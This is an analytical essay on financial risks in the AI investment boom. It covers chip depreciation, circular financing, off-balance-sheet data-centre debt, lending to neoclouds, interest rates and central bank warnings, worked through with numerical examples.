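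The Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation of Nvidia's accounting is weak evidence that circular financing has inflated the company's profits. It is unclear whether the investigation concerns the guarantees. It is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Nvidia also faces questions about how it recorded sales in Singapore, which have no obvious connection to loans.

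Circular financing does little harm if enough money eventually comes from outside the circle. In November 2025 the analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that AI revenue covered only about a sixth of the industry's investment, though he judged the boom was not yet a bubble. Data centres last for several years, so a year's revenue doesn't have to cover a year's investment, but the lower the ratio, the longer they have to keep earning.

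### How long a chip lasts

A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, deducting part of it from profit each year as depreciation. If chips worth $60 billion will last six years, the company deducts $10 billion a year. If they will last only three, it should deduct $20 billion a year. The longer estimate makes profits look $10 billion higher in each of the first three years and defers that cost to later years.

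In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, accused cloud companies of overstating how long their equipment would last. According to Nolan, Burry estimated that this would inflate the industry's profits by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He thought it could overstate Oracle's earnings by as much as 27% and Meta's by 21%.

Burry's total comes to about $59 billion a year. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are earning operating profits at a rate of about $458 billion a year, so even if those three bore all of it, their profits would fall by only about an eighth. But Burry made his estimate before the companies raised their 2026 spending plans, so the same method would now produce a larger figure.

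Nvidia replied that its customers use lifetimes of four to six years because the chips last that long. Kress said chips the company had sold about six years earlier were still running at full capacity. This answers the charge that chips wear out quickly, but a working chip can still lose most of its value if a newer one does the same job with much less electricity. The rent customers pay for old chips would be better evidence than whether the chips still run.

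The companies don't agree on how long servers last. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster development of AI. Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, which lowered its expected depreciation for that year by $2.9 billion. The two companies may use their servers differently, but the opposite changes show how much these estimates depend on judgement.

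That judgement now affects more of the spending. According to 财联社, about 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the latest quarter went on short-lived assets such as chips, compared with half of it a year earlier.

The growth in spending threatens profits more than the disputed equipment lifetimes do. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter and spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. If it kept spending at that rate, quarterly depreciation would eventually reach $51.4 billion too, because it would write off as much equipment each quarter as it bought. Shorter lifetimes would only make depreciation reach that level sooner. That $43 billion increase is more than Alphabet's entire operating profit for the quarter.

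Alphabet will therefore need a lot of new revenue just to keep its profits at their current level. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue grew by nearly $16 billion over the past year, so Alphabet may well succeed if that growth continues for several years. But it has not yet deducted most of what it paid for its data centres from its profits.

### Settled profits leave little for uncertainty to explain

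Stroukal uses both Pástor's theory and the companies' strong profits as reasons to doubt that AI is a simple bubble. But for any one company, the two arguments weaken each other. In Pástor and Veronesi's formula, five percentage points of uncertainty about growth over 20 years raise a company's value by 65%, while one point raises it by only 2%. If Microsoft's future profits were as predictable as its past ones suggest, uncertainty could explain almost none of its share price.

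The two arguments could apply to different companies. Microsoft's profits might justify most of its price, while uncertainty might justify the high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. A defence of the whole market then has to justify each company's price separately, and strong results at Microsoft are no reason to pay more for OpenAI.

Heavy investment makes this division less clear. Alphabet now has more than $1 trillion of commitments, which makes it harder to predict than when it earned most of its money from search advertising. That uncertainty may now add more to its value, but it also means that Alphabet's past profits are a worse guide to its future. An investor who uses this uncertainty to justify Alphabet's share price can't also treat its present profits as safe.

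## Debt, interest rates and the need for cash

Dalio and Pástor may agree more about debt than about share prices, if e15's page description correctly attributes a warning about debt to Pástor. The description begins by saying that high share prices need not be what bursts the AI bubble, which is close to what Dalio wrote in November 2025. Stroukal claims in the column itself that debt pays for more and more AI investment and that trouble could reach banks and credit funds.

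Stroukal made his claim in mid-October. A month later, the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) published detailed estimates of AI borrowing, which make the claim much easier to check.

### How AI companies borrow

Companies borrowed more than $680 billion for AI computing in 2026 up to October, about five times as much as in all of 2023, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. The figures come from the Fed's Financial Stability Report of 13 November. This borrowing made up about 31% of new investment-grade bonds (those with a low risk of default) from companies outside finance in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023.

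| Type of obligation | Amount | Who owes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt on company balance sheets | About $800 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle |
| Publicly traded debt for AI computing | Over $1.1 trillion | All borrowers |
| Leases that have not yet begun | Over $1 trillion | The same seven companies |
| Purchase contracts and guarantees | Over $2 trillion | The same seven companies |
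| Private credit (loans from investment funds) | No reliable total | Mostly smaller companies and single projects |

The amounts overlap, so adding them would count some debt twice. The first amount is also slightly uncertain. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the seven companies had passed $800 billion by the middle of the year, but Fed Governor Michael Barr said in November that he expected them to pass it by year's end.

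Ordinary bonds are the simplest form of debt. If Microsoft sells a bond to pay for a data centre and the data centre fails, Microsoft still repays the bond with income from its other business.

Meta kept the debt for its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana off its balance sheet by putting the project in a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80%. The bonds had an A+ rating but yielded 6.58%, far more than US government bonds paid at the time. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the deal in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*.

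Leases have a similar effect. A cloud company promises to rent a data centre for years, and the owner borrows against the promised rent. Under US accounting rules, the cloud company records the lease as a liability only when it starts to use the building.

Smaller companies also borrow against their chips. The chipmaker may reassure the lender with a residual-value guarantee, which is a promise to pay the difference if the chips are worth less than a set amount on a set date.

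The Fed's total of more than $3 trillion for leases, contracts and guarantees is less alarming than it sounds. It is a maximum, and counts a dollar due in 15 years the same as a dollar due today. At 5% interest, a trillion dollars of rent spread evenly over 15 years is worth about $690 billion now. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and found that guarantees for other companies make up only about 4% of it. Most of the rest is rent and orders for the companies' own use.

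That is good evidence against the idea that big technology companies have secretly guaranteed everyone else's debts. It is less reassuring about a fall in demand, because a company has to pay for its own leases and orders even if it no longer needs them. The guarantees are also concentrated. Nvidia's largest, for a data-centre campus in Ohio, could cost it up to $105 billion if tenants became insolvent or stopped paying, though the maximum declines over 20 years.

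The ECB gives a higher total, more than $4 trillion, but it adds Anthropic to the same seven companies and uses a different method.

### From missing revenue to unpaid loans

The New York University professor Scott Galloway has pointed out that demand for data centres increasingly comes from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 财联社's *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫，或在2028年大选前破裂并引发衰退* (2026) ("Former SEC chair's verdict: AI is a bubble and may burst before the 2028 election, causing a recession"). If one of them earned less than it planned and cut the computing power it rents from a "neocloud" (a company such as CoreWeave that buys AI chips and rents them out), the neocloud would have less income but owe the same interest.

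Say the neocloud bought $100 million of chips. A bank lent it $60 million, a private credit fund lent $20 million and agreed that the bank would be repaid first, and shareholders put in the remaining $20 million. If the neocloud defaults and the chips sell for only $50 million, the shareholders and the fund lose everything, and the bank loses $10 million. The price may well be that low, because other neoclouds would have lost customers too and would be selling the same chips.

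If Nvidia had guaranteed that the chips would be worth $60 million, it would pay the missing $10 million and the bank would lose nothing. But Nvidia would have to pay just as its own sales were falling, so the guarantee protects the bank much better against one borrower's default than against a bust across the whole industry.

If the tenant is Microsoft, however, it would have to keep paying rent on a half-empty data centre, so the lenders would get their money and Microsoft's shareholders would bear the loss. Long leases with rich tenants therefore move much of the risk to the companies best able to carry it. If profits disappoint, the ECB expects the debt to appear gradually on the big companies' balance sheets and their credit ratings to worsen.

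A borrower can default just because its revenue arrives late. Jan Vašík, co-founder of the Czech fund Quartum Capital, told Boháč that an excellent investment becomes a mediocre one if it pays for itself in seven years instead of five, even though the technology works just as well.

Debt makes such a delay much more dangerous. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and will bring in $200 million in a single payment. An owner who requires a return of 10% a year would value that payment at $124 million if it came in five years and $103 million if it came in seven, so the project is worth building either way. But if the payment took seven years, an owner who had borrowed half the cost for five years would have no income when the loan came due. That owner would need a new lender while the project was behind schedule, and might have to sell the data centre even though it was worth building.

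Using Pástor's theory to defend the AI boom leaves out debt. In his models with Veronesi, investors can wait decades for the average outcome to justify the price, and no creditor can force them to sell earlier. Dalio's argument about the need for cash is much stronger for borrowers than for shareholders without debts.

### Why losses on debt spread further

An investor who owns shares outright and sees them halve in value is poorer and will probably spend less. But the investor has not defaulted on any debt, so the direct loss falls on no one else.

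A lender usually owes money too. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, funded by $90 of deposits and $10 of its own capital. If it loses $2 on AI loans, it has $98 of loans and $8 of capital. To get its capital back to 10% of its loans without raising new money, it has to cut its loans to $80. The $2 loss leads to an $18 cut in lending, much of which could affect businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

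Banks that start with spare capital can absorb the $2 loss and keep lending, which is the main reason the same loss can be harmless in one year and disastrous in another.

Investment funds can also spread losses. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend mainly to smaller firms) hold much of the riskier debt behind data centres. Some of these funds were under strain before any large AI default. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* ("Major Fed report: AI pushes up share valuations, data-centre boom comparable to the early internet"), reports that the prices of business development companies had fallen, investors were taking out more than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals.

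Limits on withdrawals protect a fund from having to sell its loans cheaply. However, investors who can't get cash from the fund may sell other assets, and listed shares are among the easiest to sell. A problem in private credit could reach the stock market this way even if listed companies were doing well, which is close to what Dalio predicts.

Barr warned in November that opaque financing can deepen a sell-off because "it is hard to know where risk resides." Lenders who don't know which funds hold bad AI loans may cut lending to all of them. In December 2007, Citigroup took back $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet investment vehicles to prevent forced sales. Investors who had judged the bank by its published debts had underestimated its risks.

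### Uncertainty helps shareholders and hurts lenders

Pástor's theory implies that the same uncertainty that raises the value of an AI company's shares lowers the value of risky loans to the company.

Suppose a company owes $80 and will be worth exactly $100 when the debt comes due. Its lenders get $80 and its shareholders get $20. Now suppose it will be worth either $50 or $150, with equal probability. Its expected value is still $100, but the lenders get either $50 or $80, which averages $65. The shareholders get either nothing or $70, which averages $35. Uncertainty has moved $15 of expected value from the lenders to the shareholders, because only the shareholders gain when the company is worth more than $100.

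If investors were as unsure of AI profits as the rational-uncertainty account assumes, heavily indebted AI companies should be paying high interest rates. Some evidence fits this. The ECB found that the extra yield on hyperscalers' bonds had widened, and Hyperion had to offer a high yield despite its good rating. But according to 樊's account of the Fed report, the extra yield on corporate bonds in general was still below its long-run median and had risen only slightly for riskier companies.

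Borrowing by Microsoft and Alphabet need not be a warning sign, because both could repay their bonds even if AI earned very little. The same isn't true of neoclouds, whose lenders depend on AI revenue for repayment. Someone who defends high share prices by stressing how uncertain AI profits are should therefore worry more about loans to neoclouds than someone who thinks the profits are safe.

### What a rise in rates does to share prices

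Dalio expects rising interest rates to burst the bubble. In the earlier example, a rise in the required return, r, from 10% to 11% lowered the price of a share with certain growth by 20%. It lowered the price of a share whose growth could be either 4% or 8% by 29%. The table shows what the second share would be worth at each growth rate.

| Dividend growth | Price at r = 10% | Price at r = 11% | Change |
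| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 16.7 | 14.3 | −14% |
| 8% | 50.0 | 33.3 | −33% |
| Either 4% or 8% (the average of the two rows above) | 33.3 | 23.8 | −29% |

Prices are multiples of next year's dividend. At the start, the possibility of 8% growth makes up three-quarters of the uncertain share's price. After the rise, that possibility is worth a third less, which accounts for seven-eighths of the share's total fall in price. Its premium over the share with certain growth shrinks from 33% to 19%.

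Borrowing turns this difference into forced sales. Suppose two investors each hold $100 of shares, half of it bought with a broker's loan, and the broker requires each investor's own money to make up at least 35% of the holding. After a 20% fall, the investor in the certain share has $80 of shares and a $50 loan. The investor's own $30 is 37.5% of the holding, so the broker doesn't force a sale.

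The investor in the uncertain share has only $71.40 of shares, of which $21.40, or 30%, is the investor's own, and has to add cash or sell about $10 of shares. Such sales can set off the chain of falling prices that Dalio describes, even though nobody in the example was irrational at the start and the higher rate fully justified the first fall.

Americans owed their brokers a record $1.5 trillion in June 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier. Jakub Rochlitz, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told Boháč that this was about 4.6% of GDP, compared with 3% at the peak of the dot-com boom. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, because shares are also worth more relative to the economy than they were then. Rochlitz doesn't think the debt proves there is a bubble. But households held a record 48% of their financial assets in shares, so forced sales would hurt many people who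 had never borrowed.

Hedge funds also had more leverage than at any time since the Fed's data began in 2013, and a small number of funds accounted for most of it. They use it to trade government bonds as well as shares, so they could lose money in both markets at once if yields jumped.

### Why rates were rising

Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.02% on 4 December 2026, up from 4.86% on 7 November. An equal rise in r would lower the uncertain share in the example by about 6%. r would have to rise by about 1.9 percentage points to lower it by 43%, which is how far Micron had fallen from its peak. The rise in bond yields was far too small to explain the fall in AI companies' share prices, unless investors also started to demand a much higher reward for risk.

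In Singapore, Dalio said the supply of debt was putting pressure on rates. AI companies issue a growing share of that debt, but they don't seem to be the main cause of the pressure. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) attributes the considerable rise in long-term yields to worries about government finances and to higher inflation fuelled by rising energy prices. Major central banks were also raising their rates.

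The most direct evidence on AI borrowing comes from a letter that ECB president Christine Lagarde sent to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November. Lagarde (2026) wrote that large bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs in dollars and euros. The sales had only small, temporary effects on similar companies' bonds and no significant effect on government yields. This finding covers the euro market, though, and she expected AI companies to borrow much more in the coming years.

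Government borrowing is probably the bigger influence on US interest rates. The federal deficit was about 6% of GDP despite roughly full employment, and net interest payments in the first ten months of the fiscal year were $117 billion, or 14%, higher than a year earlier, according to Axios' *3 headlines that explain America's debt situation* (2026). So Dalio could be right that high rates will bring down AI shares, even if AI companies did little to raise those rates.

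Higher rates alone can't do much damage to the largest companies' finances. If the seven companies in the Fed's data had to refinance all $800 billion of their debt at once, an extra percentage point would cost them $8 billion a year, less than Microsoft earns in a month. The companies at risk are those that have to keep borrowing because their data centres don't yet pay for themselves.

### The view from central banks

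In September and October, the Fed asked 23 market contacts what could shake the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. The most common answer was AI, which 87% named, up from 50% in the spring. The survey measures worry and is weak evidence of how likely a crisis is. Many respondents were thinking of AI-driven cyberattacks as well as debt and share prices.

In its review, the ECB judged that AI share prices depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations". Its economists compared the rapid shift to debt with the dot-com and subprime bubbles. They listed debts that don't appear as debts, sales that the seller helps finance, credit ratings that investors may not trust, loans that outlast the equipment, and leverage outside the banks.

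Borrowing for AI computing is similar in form to subprime lending, but the borrowers are less similar. Many American households with subprime mortgages could repay only if house prices kept rising. Most companies that have borrowed for AI computing have investment-grade ratings, and several make very large profits from other businesses. The neoclouds are closer to the subprime borrowers, since many need either rising revenue or new loans to repay their debts.

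The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, compared the AI boom with earlier investment booms and saw "potential downside risks in the near term", according to Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). In November Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said the world economy was "standing on one leg, on the AI leg", and that a wobble could cause financial trouble.

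Some at the central bankers' summer meeting in Portugal, which Reuters covered, also worried that AI might succeed too well. If it replaced workers on a large scale, people would have less to spend, and the resulting recession could undermine investment in AI. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, itself a large private lender, thought that AI could threaten financial stability whether it did better or worse than expected. This is an uncomfortable position for lenders, who gain nothing extra if AI exceeds expectations.

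None of these institutions predicted a crash or gave a date for one. Their job is to spot dangers early, and they get more blame for missing a crisis than for warning of one that never comes. Their warnings therefore support Dalio's account of how a bust could spread much more than they support his claim that one is close.

### Gensler's recession forecast

Gary Gensler, the former SEC chairman, told CNN on 16 November that he expected a downturn to start before the presidential election of November 2028. "The only question is if it's a soft recession or something more dramatic," he said (Wilkins, 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”*).

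He based this on the speed of the investment. According to Коммерсантъ's *Экс-глава SEC Генслер* (2026) ("Former SEC head Gensler"), companies were putting about $800 billion a year into AI infrastructure, and the big technology companies were spending five times as much as three years earlier, which he considered too much, too quickly. He argues that capital markets often pay for a new technology's infrastructure long before the revenue arrives, and that the spending eventually levels off and shrinks, citing electricity in the 1920s and the Internet in the 1990s.

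Gensler thinks that the largest technology companies will probably survive but that neoclouds could go bankrupt, because their debts would make it hard for them to withstand a fall in demand. He also thinks that circular financing and off-balance-sheet deals hide how much lenders could lose. Even so, 财联社 reports that he expects a downturn similar to the one after the dot-com crash and milder than the one in 2008.

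A recession could happen without any defaults. Slok estimated in the summer that AI spending had added a percentage point to US GDP. If companies stopped increasing that spending, the economy would lose this source of growth, and if they cut it, output would fall directly. Credit losses would add to the damage.

Gensler's forecast is easier to test than Dalio's, but a recession alone would be weak evidence for it. The United States has had 12 recessions since 1948, or one every six or seven years, so the chance of one starting in any two-year period is roughly a quarter. Gensler would deserve credit if a recession began with cuts in AI investment and failures among neoclouds, but little if it began with an oil shock.

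The economist Ed Yardeni disagrees with him and thinks the autumn's fall may be only a correction. He calls the market a "self-correcting bubble", in which worries about high prices keep them from rising too far. He also points out that chipmakers trade at lower multiples of profits than the market as a whole. That is a good reply to the claim that shares are too expensive, but it doesn't address Gensler's concern about lending, because a neocloud can default on its loans even when Nvidia's shares are cheap.

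### How much banks could lose

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data-centre developers, AI project companies, private credit funds and the utilities that supply them. The banks' combined capital is somewhat more than $1 trillion. But exposure is what they would lose if every borrower repaid nothing, and much of it is to companies that are very unlikely to default.

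If borrowers owing a tenth of the debt defaulted and the banks recovered 60% of it, the banks would lose about $40 billion. Even if borrowers owing a quarter defaulted and the banks recovered only half, they would lose $125 billion, which would be painful but leave most of their capital intact. The Fed includes these exposures in its annual stress test and describes the banking system as sound and resilient, with capital near record levels.

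Higher rates weaken this protection a little. When yields rise, the fixed-rate bonds that banks own lose value. These losses had been shrinking in the spring, according to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, but were still large in November. A bank that needed cash in a crisis might have to sell the bonds and take the loss. It could then face AI defaults and losses on government bonds at the same time.

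The ECB is similarly calm about euro area banks. It doesn't consider their direct exposure to a fall in AI assets significant and describes their capital, cash reserves and profits as strong. Its main concern is the banks' close links with investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system. Outsiders know least about those lenders, so the estimates of bank losses above are probably too low for a severe bust.

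Long-term debt offers further protection, because a company with a fixed-rate bond due in 2045 doesn't have to find a new lender during a bad year. But a loan that outlasts the equipment it paid for can hurt the lender. Suppose a company borrows $100 at 6.58% and repays it in equal yearly instalments over 20 years. After six years it still owes about $82. Buildings and power lines bought with the loan may well be worth that much, but if the money went into chips, the lender may have little left to sell.
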